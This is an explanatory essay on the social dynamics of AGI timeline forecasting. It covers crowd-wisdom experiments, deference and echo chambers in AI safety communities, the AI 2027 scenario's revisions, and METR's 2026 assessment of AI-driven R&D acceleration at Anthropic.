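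Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and three people forecast 2038, 2031 and 2027, for an average of 2032. If the person who said 2038 moves a tenth of the way toward the average and the others move halfway, the new average rises to 2032.8. If the person who said 2027 is the one who moves only a tenth of the way, it falls to 2031.3. Exchanging estimates helps only if the people who move least tend to be right. In a centralized network, the group moves toward whoever has the most influence, whether or not that person is accurate.

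Centralization can't explain why the Zurich result was less encouraging, because those students all had equal influence too. Part of the explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Becker's team measured whether the average got closer to the truth, while Lorenz's team also measured how central the truth was in the range of answers. A group can improve on the first measure and get worse on the second. The collective error in Zurich fell slightly, but the statistical evidence was mixed. Lorenz's team also suspected that the fall came from the kind of average they had shown the students. For the population density of Switzerland, the truth was 184 people per square kilometer and the median first guess was 130, but a few huge guesses pushed the mean to 2,644. Seeing means like that pulled low guesses upward, which happened to be the right direction.

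The starting estimates matter as well. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralization depends on how the initial estimates are distributed. Suppose AGI arrives in 2034 and five people forecast 2032, 2033, 2034, 2035 and 2116. The average is 2050, which is further from the truth than any of the first four forecasts, so a dominant member would probably help. If the forecasts were spread evenly around the truth, a dominant member would probably do harm. AGI forecasts often have a long late tail, so equal influence isn't necessarily best.

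In most of these experiments, people could exchange only numbers. Becker's review includes a 2018 study in which small groups that discussed a question gave more accurate estimates than large crowds of people answering alone, apparently because group members could share arguments. He is less optimistic about yes-or-no questions, where confident people tend to be right only when the majority is already right, so discussion could strengthen a wrong majority.

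### How discussion can make a group more extreme

When people average their forecasts, the result stays within their original range, but discussion among people who already lean the same way can move the whole group beyond it. Psychologists call this group polarization. For example, five people with median AGI forecasts between 2031 and 2035 might discuss them and end up with medians between 2028 and 2030.

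One reason people in a group can grow more confident after talking is that they pool their arguments. Suppose four people each know two arguments for AGI before 2035 that the others haven't heard, and all four know the same argument against it. Each argument for early AGI multiplies its odds by 1.5, and the argument against divides them by 1.5. Starting from even odds, each person gives early AGI a 60% chance. After sharing, they all know eight arguments for and one against, so each should give it a 94% chance.

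This reasoning is correct if the eight arguments are independent and the group has looked equally hard on both sides. If a fair search would have turned up seven more arguments against, the right answer was still 50%. A group that attracted people who already expected early AGI may never have done that search. So you can't tell whether a move to a more extreme forecast is an error without knowing how the group found its arguments.

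Group polarization can also happen without any arguments. Suppose everyone wants to seem a little more far-sighted than the typical member. They hear that the group's median is 2033 and say 2032, which makes the new median 2032, and next time they say 2031. A group that admires caution could drift toward later dates in the same way. People who forecast anonymously would have much less reason to impress others but would still hear the same arguments, so comparing their forecasts with public ones would help show whether arguments or the wish to impress was moving the group.

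### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

Nobody can check everything, so everyone has to trust other people about most things. Nguyen (2020), in *Echo chambers and epistemic bubbles*, argues that echo chambers exploit this need, so their members may not be fully to blame for what they believe. Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers, whose members have actively excluded and discredited relevant voices, from epistemic bubbles, where those voices are missing, perhaps by accident.

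Nguyen tells the two apart by how people respond to the missing evidence, which he argues can shatter a bubble but may reinforce an echo chamber. Suppose two people each give AGI before 2035 a 60% chance, and both read a critical article by an economist. One lives in a bubble and has never seen such criticism. She thinks the economist would be twice as likely to write the article if early AGI were false, so her estimate falls to 43%. The other lives in an echo chamber, where his group has taught him that economists attack the idea because it threatens them, and that they will attack harder as it comes true. He thinks the article is 1.2 times as likely if early AGI is true, so his estimate rises to 64%.

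The same thing could happen in a group with long timelines if its members had come to believe that anyone who predicts early AGI is selling something. They could then treat each new prediction as further proof of a sales campaign.

The test has a weakness, because some sources deserve distrust. A physicist who throws away letters about perpetual-motion machines isn't in a worrying kind of echo chamber. The definitions are also open to dispute, and *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* calls them "a tricky matter". Asking why people distrust a source is more informative. Their distrust is a judgment about evidence if they can point to the source's past mistakes and would trust it again if its record improved. But if they distrust people for disagreeing with the group, no outsider can correct the group.

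### When agreement is good evidence

A group can become more certain without learning anything new about AI, but its agreement can still deserve weight. Each member who reasoned separately adds some evidence. Members who all relied on one sound source are still right to believe it, but their number adds almost no evidence. For example, if fifty passengers say the train leaves at 9:14, they have probably all read the same timetable. Their claim is credible because timetables are usually right, and it would be almost as credible coming from one passenger.

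The dates alone don't show which kind of agreement this is. It helps to have each person's forecast, with reasons, from before they heard anyone else's. If most of them had already said 2031 to 2033 for different reasons, their agreement is strong evidence. If they ranged from 2029 to 2060 and then converged, it matters what changed their minds. They may have learned something about AI, such as how fast costs were falling, or they may have learned only what the group believes, as when someone says "everyone sensible seems to think 2031."

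Another check is to give the same evidence to several groups that can't communicate with one another. The 2021 review of cascades describes an experiment with separate online music markets, in which people could see what others in their own market had downloaded. The same songs ranked very differently in popularity from one market to another. A cascade would be an unlikely explanation if five isolated groups of forecasters all settled near 2031. But if each group agreed internally, and the groups' dates ranged from 2029 to 2060, the agreement within each group would have come mostly from how its members talked to one another.

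Separate groups can still share a mistake if they all rely on the same misleading chart. Detecting this requires asking people what date they would give without the chart, and checking how well similar charts predicted past events. If fifty people forecast AGI in 2031 but forty of them would abandon that date without the chart, the chart's record matters far more than their agreement.

If a surprisingly strong test result makes early AGI more likely, a surprisingly weak one must make it less likely, though perhaps by a different amount. A group that becomes more confident that AGI will arrive in 2031 after either kind of result isn't getting that confidence from the tests.

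## Community norms around short timelines

Many of the people who expect AGI soon know one another, or at least read the same things. They post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, work at AI safety organizations or AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, and follow each other on X. Members of these circles have worried for years that they copy one another's timelines. Most of the evidence about whether they do comes from posts and comments in which people describe what they have seen or why they changed their minds.

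### Announcing a date

In October 2022, Sam Clarke wrote in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* that asking people for their timelines had become fashionable. He suspected that few who answered had formed their own view, and that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people. People who kept hearing the same dates could then conclude that the community had the question "pretty worked out".

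Publishing a numerical forecast lets other people check it, but they can easily misread it. Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* after someone misrepresented his beliefs. He gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 and a 75% chance by 2045, and gave even odds that AI would be doing half of all knowledge work within ten years of AGI. Together, these imply about a one-in-eight chance that AGI arrives by 2027 and AI does half of all knowledge work by 2037. One reader treated that chance as a prediction, replying that if Alexander meant the 25%, he should bet on employment starting to collapse in 2027 or 2028.

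Some people dislike giving numbers at all. One researcher on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, thought that probabilities encouraged cascades and shallow alliances, and that they mixed questions the forecaster had studied with ones he hadn't, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years.

### Deferring to respected figures

Clarke wanted people without their own view to say whose view they were using, as in "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". (Ajeya Cotra built the 2020 model based on the computing power of the human brain.) A commenter pointed out that "defer" can mean several things. Suppose you give AGI by 2035 an 80% chance and a forecaster you respect gives it 60%. If you adopt her number, you drop to 60%. If you split the difference, you drop to 70%. But if you both started from even odds and used entirely separate evidence, her 60% is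 a further reason to expect AGI by 2035. Multiplying your odds of 4 to 1 by her odds of 1.5 to 1 gives 6 to 1, which raises your estimate to about 86%. If you had both relied on the same chart, multiplying would count it twice.

That month, 91 users of the two forums told Clarke and a colleague which three people they deferred to most, in order. The most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organizers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because the three held views that depended on similar assumptions, so someone who deferred to all of them was getting fewer than three independent opinions.

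Respondents may have exaggerated their independence, since having your own view is admired in these circles. One later thought they might have been too eager to claim an independent view, when they really had a mix of confusion, disagreements with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from those around them. The survey had only 91 respondents, all self-selected. But it suggests that deference didn't always favor very early dates, because Cotra's median in 2022 was 2040.

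People can also defer without noticing. Another commenter on Clarke's post argued that people who hear technical reasons for a particular AI timeline may think the reasons persuaded them when they are mostly trusting the speaker. They also hear only the reasons the speaker chose to share. Clarke replied to a similar point that finding an argument convincing isn't deference. That is true, but it is hard for people to tell whether they were persuaded by the argument or by their trust in the speaker.

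In March 2026, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* described its author's past deference to well-known forecasters. The author had reasoned that they were smarter and had thought about AI for far longer, so one might as well assign each of them a face of a die, roll it, and plan a career around the result. Averaging their dates would be better, because it would cancel out some of their individual errors.

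The author rejected the die for other reasons. Someone who copies a date can't tell how new evidence should change it, and every copied answer makes surveys and prediction markets less informative. There is also no neutral way to choose whom to copy, because choosing superforecasters favors calibration and choosing lab leaders favors inside information. The version of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum drew no comments.

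### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to popularize the idea that misaligned AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky's 2022 essay, usually called "Death with Dignity", treated this outcome as virtually certain. Ben Garfinkel responded with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, arguing that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

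Garfinkel listed some of Yudkowsky's old forecasts as evidence. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001, he apparently thought his own small team would build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement writing an AI that could rewrite itself and wouldn't need much computing power. Garfinkel admitted he had cherry-picked these examples. He was most concerned about newcomers, who might defer to famous members without knowing how much others disagreed.

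One alignment researcher replied that a mixed record comes with breaking new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly avoided making big claims. This researcher would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence but still take his overall picture very seriously. Another commenter suggested moving toward his estimates without adopting them. A reader might then conclude "we're probably doomed" but not "99% chance of doom".

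A third commenter thought the exact number mattered a great deal, because work to prevent a pandemic from wiping out humanity is useful only if AI doesn't wipe it out anyway. Someone who gives AI a 99.99% chance of killing everyone should therefore value that work 5,000 times less than someone who gives it 50%.

Garfinkel later agreed that he hadn't done enough to defend his conclusion about how much to defer, and that he should have explained how he chose the examples. He still thought they showed a bias toward dramatic predictions. He also noted that "Death with Dignity" caused a big reaction even though it contained no significant new arguments. Some readers may have been thinking about the old arguments properly for the first time, but the reaction is among the better evidence that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people independently of his reasons.

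### Private views and private evidence

Many members distinguish their "inside view", based on their own reasoning, from their "all-things-considered view", which also weighs what other people think. Mixing them up leads to double counting. Suppose a forecaster's own reasoning leads her to 2030, but she gives equal weight to a survey estimate of 2050 and announces 2040. A reader who averages her answer with the same survey estimate gets 2045, so the survey has counted for three-quarters of his forecast instead of half.

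Publishing only the inside view avoids this but can mislead readers about what the forecaster expects overall. One commenter, who gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research within five years, said they usually stated numbers closer to their inside view to avoid "deference cascades". Their full view had a somewhat later median and a wider spread, so anyone who took the public number as their full view would think they expected automation sooner than they did.

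In 2021 this distinction came up in an argument under Kokotajlo's post *What will the twenties look like if AGI is 30 years away*. He had called timelines of 20 years or more "long". A critic objected that this made a radical position sound like the consensus, when Cotra's report, the most comprehensive investigation available, had a median of 2055. The critic worried about information cascades, particularly since almost no solid defenses of the view that AGI was less than 20 years away existed in public, or in private as far as the critic knew.

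Kokotajlo thought cascades were making timelines longer. People he had polled gave notably shorter timelines in their inside views than in their all-things-considered views. He added that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so, or were evasive about why, because they feared their arguments could help somebody build it, and that the public considered early dates weirder than late ones. He rightly called the poll weak evidence. It suggests that deference was pulling his respondents toward later dates, but it doesn't show whether those dates were less accurate.

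He was less convincing when he said that everyone he considered reasonable had a median between 2 and 40 years away, and that forecasts of more than 50 years were "pretty silly". If people's forecasts help determine whether he considers them reasonable, the people he considers reasonable will agree to some extent. Still, a 38-year range allows a lot of disagreement. Kokotajlo also accepted the complaint about the terms "short" and "long", and edited his post to recommend numbers instead.

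Many people can repeat a claim based on private evidence before anyone asks where it came from. A commenter on Clarke's post recalled that in 2018 over a dozen people had said AI was about to reach some milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, who had heard it from other smart people, and all of them were passing on the opinion of Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The commenter had forgotten the milestone but remembered that AI reached it about a year later.

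Employees' social media posts have a similar influence. One LessWrong user moved their AGI forecast to 2027 or 2028 after reading posts on X by staff at OpenAI and xAI, reasoning that the staff had inside information. But insiders disagree with one another, as Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that AI self-improvement would run into many bottlenecks. A reader's timeline could therefore depend on which employees they follow.

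### Votes, likes and bets

By voting on posts, readers influence which forecasts other people see. Suppose five people write posts predicting AGI in 2028, 2033, 2038, 2045 and 2060, and the posts get 50, 25, 10, 10 and 5 votes. If views are proportional to votes, half of all views go to the 2028 post, although the median prediction is 2038.

According to *How to game the METR plot*, two popular AI safety researchers announced massive updates to their forecasts on the day METR published its result for Claude Opus 4.5, and more than 200 people liked this within six hours. METR's test had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which frontier models had progressed in 2025. The likes show how quickly a large update can attract attention, but not how many readers changed their own forecasts.

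Bets should discourage people from exaggerating, but they are awkward to arrange when one side thinks money may soon be worthless. One solution is for the skeptic to pay first. Suppose he gives a believer $100 today, and she owes him $200 in five years if AGI hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, she should accept only if she thinks AGI is at least 50% likely by then. The reader who challenged Alexander got as far as discussing odds, but also wanted to agree on what counted as "knowledge work". People who expect AGI soon can also buy shares, and one LessWrong commenter recommended options on the Nasdaq. However, technology stocks could rise just because AI is a good business.

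### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

In June 2025, the LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested that the community pause and reconsider its focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in June 2025. Its author, Valentine, compared the community's mood to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. He thought some members might be projecting old emotional pain onto AI, though he admitted this would be hard to disprove.

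The first commenter to reply said that 2028 was too early for such a test. Most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and waiting until 2028 made no sense on about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Valentine answered, "I honestly didn't know that." Almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. He had joined the community in 2011, so if he had the wrong impression of what its members believed, outsiders who see only the most popular posts probably have an even less accurate one.

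Others disagreed about what to do. One thought 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to check. Another said people should relax now and work harder as AGI gets closer, which is the reverse of Valentine's plan. Valentine also wondered whether the dates in *AI 2027* were sincere or meant to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short, and that his median estimate had since shifted later by about a year, to the end of 2028.

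Valentine's theory makes one testable prediction, which is that forecast dates should keep moving later if fear makes them too early. He considered this a slow and noisy test, but the results so far don't support his theory. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026, and researchers in large surveys have mostly given dates that were too late. AI models can also complete much longer tasks than they could when he wrote, so January 2028 is unlikely to feel much like June 2025.

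### When urgency looks like probability

A group can sensibly spend most of its time preparing for early dates that it considers unlikely. Suppose it puts the chance of AGI by 2031 at 20%, and expects work aimed at an early arrival to do six times as much good, if AGI comes early, as work aimed at a late arrival would do if AGI comes late. The expected value is then 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the early work and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the late work. If the group divides its time in proportion, it spends 60% on a scenario it considers 20% likely, and anyone who inferred its forecast from its projects would overestimate that likelihood by a factor of three.

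The commenter who corrected Valentine made this argument for giving very short timelines extra coverage, but still expected many people to conclude that the community had confidently predicted them. Another commenter doubted that the coverage resulted from anyone's strategy. Short forecasts get attention because they are surprising, so they are unlikely to get the right amount of it. Valentine added that most people treat a 10% chance either as nothing to worry about or as a near certainty.

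Career and grant plans make the confusion worse. One supporter of research into enhancing human intelligence reported raising it with more than five funders, all of whom said it didn't matter because timelines were short. Other members have asked whether it is ethical to have children or worth saving for retirement. Someone who has given up a PhD because of a 2028 forecast also has a personal reason to resist a forecast of 2045.

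*Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that so much discussion of timelines frightens newcomers without helping them decide what to do. It also argued that anyone who changes strategy each time a company releases a better model needs a strategy that depends less on when AGI arrives.

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that people should have "broad" timelines rather than short or long ones. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He thought well-informed people disagree so much that nobody can justify a narrow range without assuming that their peers are much less likely to be right. He estimated that a book needs about five years to have an effect and that transformative AI had a 20% chance of coming sooner, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value. He suspected that people working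 on AI safety undervalued slow projects like this.

Commenters agreed more with his forecast than with his advice. One thought most people should focus on short timelines, because it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's and because work done to prepare for early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late. Another thought the community was doing too little to prepare for early AGI, since researchers working on problems other than alignment hardly ever asked how those problems would be solved in time. Several people wondered how to explain a wide distribution to friends. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.

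### The argument over METR's paper

METR's 2025 paper on time horizons quickly became a shared reference point, and *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked how LessWrong users were interpreting it. Its author pointed out that the paper's chart had few data points, and that even if the trend continued in a straight line, AI would only reach month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Because important new ideas can take as long as a PhD, the author thought the chart was more consistent with AGI between the mid-2030s and 2040. The argument that AI would speed up its own development seemed circular to the author, because it assumed that rapid trial and error with current methods leads to AGI. The author was surprised to be the only one saying this, and questioned the community's "group epistemics".

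Some of the replies were about evidence. One reader found it inconsistent to reject METR's chart for having too few points and then cite interest rates, a single number that depends on many other things. *AI 2027* was nearly finished before METR's paper came out, according to two of its authors, so the paper can't have caused its forecast. This was a useful correction to the post's main example. Kokotajlo said the chart had made him slightly relieved and had contributed a little to moving his median from 2027 to 2028.

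In another reply, a commenter described tightly connected clusters of people in the community with similar timelines, and said it was hard to talk anyone out of believing AGI was coming. The commenter thought fear grew as it spread, because few people can stay calm while discussing a disaster they expect in two years.

The author withdrew one argument during the discussion, and in 2026 added a note to the top of the post saying "It looks like I was wrong!" At METR's latest growth rate, AI will reach month-long tasks in 2027, earlier than the range the author took from the paper. This doesn't show whether people had good reasons for their confidence in 2025, since members of a group can copy a forecast from one another and still be right.

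METR staff have tried to restrain some of the enthusiasm. In January 2026, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR (2026) that many people overstated the precision of its measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support. Witkin was much harsher, calling the chart's popularity a worrying sign of how easily experts accept flawed research when it fits a story they already believe.

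### Pressure on skeptics and among them

Skeptics describe taking part in these forums as tiring. titotal wrote in *titotal's quick takes* that a month or two away from effective altruism topics had noticeably improved their mental health and productivity. They post under a pseudonym and have no career ties to the movement, so they wondered how stressful the discussions must be for people with more at stake. If skeptics leave because arguing is exhausting, the remaining members will agree more even if no one has changed their mind. Someone replying to *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA* wrote that it was hard to think independently about alignment "without feeling like a fool", and urged people to risk looking foolish more often.

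Another comment on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", which means rejecting a view because of who holds it. If Gary Marcus says that deep learning can't lead to AGI, and nobody in the AI safety community takes him seriously, its members might respond by expecting AGI even sooner. The commenter thought the community could ignore whole fields in the same way, including cognitive science and the history of technology.

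Skeptical circles also exert social pressure. Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that people saw short timelines as crazy, and some academics still avoid the subject. Ord notes that scientists normally stay silent until the evidence for a claim is strong, which suits laboratory results better than forecasts. Suppose ten professors each privately give AGI a 20% chance by 2032, but none thinks the estimate is solid enough to publish. Each will see nine colleagues saying nothing about AGI and may conclude that they consider the idea absurd. A student who brings it up could then get a cold response from people who privately share her concern.

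In a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic urged members to publish more in academic journals, where they would meet experts who disagreed. An academic replied that people connected with effective altruism already published a lot, including about ten papers of his own related to AI. The critic answered that such papers tend to take a probability of AGI from elsewhere and don't examine whether current methods can achieve it. If the critic is right, peer reviewers have examined the consequences of AGI timelines more than the timelines themselves.

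### Whether these communities are echo chambers

The evidence for epistemic bubbles, in which people merely don't hear certain views, is fairly good. Valentine didn't know what many of his own community's forecasters believed. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought many members had never heard that most AI experts doubt language models will scale to AGI. The academic disagreed and linked to interviews that covered the question, but the critic found only one serious discussion in them and thought its arguments were weak.

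There is less evidence of the learned distrust that would make these communities echo chambers. The comment about Marcus describes the reaction that Nguyen's test is meant to detect, but the commenter was suggesting it might happen and hadn't measured it. In the same 2025 discussion, the academic gave LessWrong an A for the quality of its reasoning, academia an A−, and online conversation outside these communities a D. Someone who holds that opinion will discount a lot of outside criticism, but his grade for academia shows that he hadn't dismissed every outside source.

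Several facts count against the charge. Members published most of the criticism cited in this section on the community's own forums, and the forecasters they criticized often answered them directly. Kokotajlo, one of the people others defer to most, suggested the deference survey. Forecasts have moved both earlier and later, and the AI safety leaders polled in 2026 gave medians ranging from 2027 to 2045.

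But most of these critics were insiders. A community can welcome arguments between members and still ignore economists or cognitive scientists, and open debate on its forums wouldn't reveal this. On current evidence, these communities look more like bubbles with a lot of deference than like echo chambers, although some smaller groups within them may be worse.

Measurements could replace much of this testimony, but only Clarke's survey and Kokotajlo's poll bear directly on deference, and both were small and informal. Nobody appears to have published a study of who talks to whom in these communities and whose forecasts move first. In 2022 a commenter on Clarke's post proposed an experiment in which researchers would ask members for a probability, show them a forecast from an expert in the field, a professor in another field or a layperson, and then ask again. Some forecasters would belong to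 the community and others would not. If members' estimates moved further toward insiders' forecasts than toward those of equally qualified outsiders, the difference would show how much a forecaster's membership affects members' trust.

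## How AI 2027 and its revisions spread

*AI 2027* is a well-documented example of a forecast spreading through these communities and beyond them. Its authors have dated each revision, and in November 2026 they and several other forecasters changed their views within days of reading the same report.

### The scenario and its first readers

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. They wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped that version and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional company, "OpenBrain", and has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and one in which they slow down.

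AI 2027 was written to make predictions concrete enough for people to check years later, so it needed specific dates. Its authors set the story in the year they thought most likely for AGI, although their median forecasts were later. The year was also in the title, so it was the easiest part to repeat without mentioning the uncertainty.

Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027 in a comment the authors displayed on its website. He said that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions, so he was endorsing the exercise, not the date. US Vice President JD Vance told a New York Times interviewer the following month that he had read it. The authors also invited disagreement and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

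### The objection to the timeline model

One of the forecasts behind the scenario extended METR's time horizons until AI could do all the coding at an AI company. In June 2025 titotal, who later helped to expose the error in LEAP's first report, published a long critique of it. The main target was the assumption that each doubling of the horizon might take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months:

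| Doublings needed | If every doubling takes 4 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| 30 | 120 months | 38 months |

Needing 30 doublings instead of 10 means starting a million times further from the goal, but in the last column it adds only a year. Even infinitely many doublings would fit within 40 months. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed acceleration than on what AI can do today, and titotal thought the forecast gave little evidence for that assumption.

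Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, which they would mostly fix, and paid a $500 bounty. They didn't think the criticisms should move their median much, and still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. By August 2026, however, Lifland and colleagues were writing that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". One of the two they listed was that people disagree strongly about how much the trend accelerates, which can lead to vastly different dates. This was close to titotal's objection. By then the group had added other methods that depended less on that acceleration.

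### Four revisions and three milestones

The group has forecast three milestones since *AI 2027*. The Automated Coder comes first, then the Superhuman AI Researcher, and then AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. The table shows the median dates for the first two:

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | 2032 |
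| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The December 2025 dates came from a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had. This was mainly because the group now expected AI to help researchers less before that point.

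In April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again, as *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* explains. METR's newest results had convinced Kokotajlo and Lifland that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo, who shortened the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete 80% of the time from three years to one. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting early automation, in public and in private, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

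Between April and August, the time left until Kokotajlo's forecast date for an Automated Coder fell from about 27 months to 15, although the group described its August forecast as only slightly shorter. When a forecast date is close, even a small shift can change the remaining time by a large proportion.

In August, Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder was November 2027. In November, he gave "2027" as his date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which he had previously expected about a year later. This change is easy to miss if you compare only the dates.

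The group has also compared events with the pace of its original story. In April it thought reality was moving about 65% as fast as *AI 2027*, and in August 70–90% as fast. In November Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. This comparison covers only the research speed-up, while the earlier ones covered many predictions, so it doesn't show that events overall were ahead of the scenario.

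### How the press reported the dates

Gary Marcus announced a postponement a month before the group published its longer dates. In January 2026 the Guardian and other outlets reported a delay, with 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. Compared with the title of *AI 2027*, that date looks like a seven-year delay. Part of the gap was a real revision, but the rest came from comparing a most likely year with a median, and from the time between automating coding and building superintelligence.

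The group had moved its dates earlier by April, but a press article in October 2026 still presented 2034 as the group's current forecast and confused the milestones. That date came from a ten-month-old forecast that the group had replaced twice.

Like journalists, the authors dropped qualifications when they titled their November post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text they wrote only that a Superhuman AI Researcher would *likely* arrive in 2027, and only if nobody deliberately slowed down. The words "after all" also suggest that they were returning to an old forecast, but their medians had been somewhat later than 2027 when they published the scenario.

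METR's time-horizon study had spread in a similar way in 2025. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised the technical paper for its warnings but complained that METR's blog and tweets had left them out before a "Twitter echo chamber" took over. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes readers treating the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argues that the study says little about AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

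### METR's report on Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and had interviewed about 15 key employees.

The main public evidence was Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that since October 2025 the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

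METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers rather than working alone. In informal Slack polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

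METR also listed reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 25% faster, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.5. The estimate could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in this conclusion.

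Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own team disagreed about it, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal.

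There are some reasons to trust that judgment. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free access to their models. It had also criticized Anthropic in May, when METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey in the report was little evidence of the overall risk. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR concluded that the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The two statements differ less than they seem to, because METR's doubling includes causes other than AI.

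*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, opens with a note by the editor Patrick Wood, who keeps his own estimate of how quickly AI's capabilities double. Wood called the report's reasoning sound, noted that it used the word "acceleration" 153 times, and shortened his estimated doubling time from 3.1 months to 3.0.

### From a doubled pace to a date in 2027

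The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the acceleration came from AI. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about 1.7 times the historical pace, the figure the group used. The same arithmetic gives about 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 at the high end.

In August, even the group's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The low end of METR's estimated range would fit that forecast, but the central estimate is far above it.

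If the central estimate is right, the group had to decide what to do with a model that had just been badly surprised. One of its methods was to keep the model and discard every simulated future that didn't match METR's estimate. It also ran several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
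| Extend AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit of each extra point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can drive an intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

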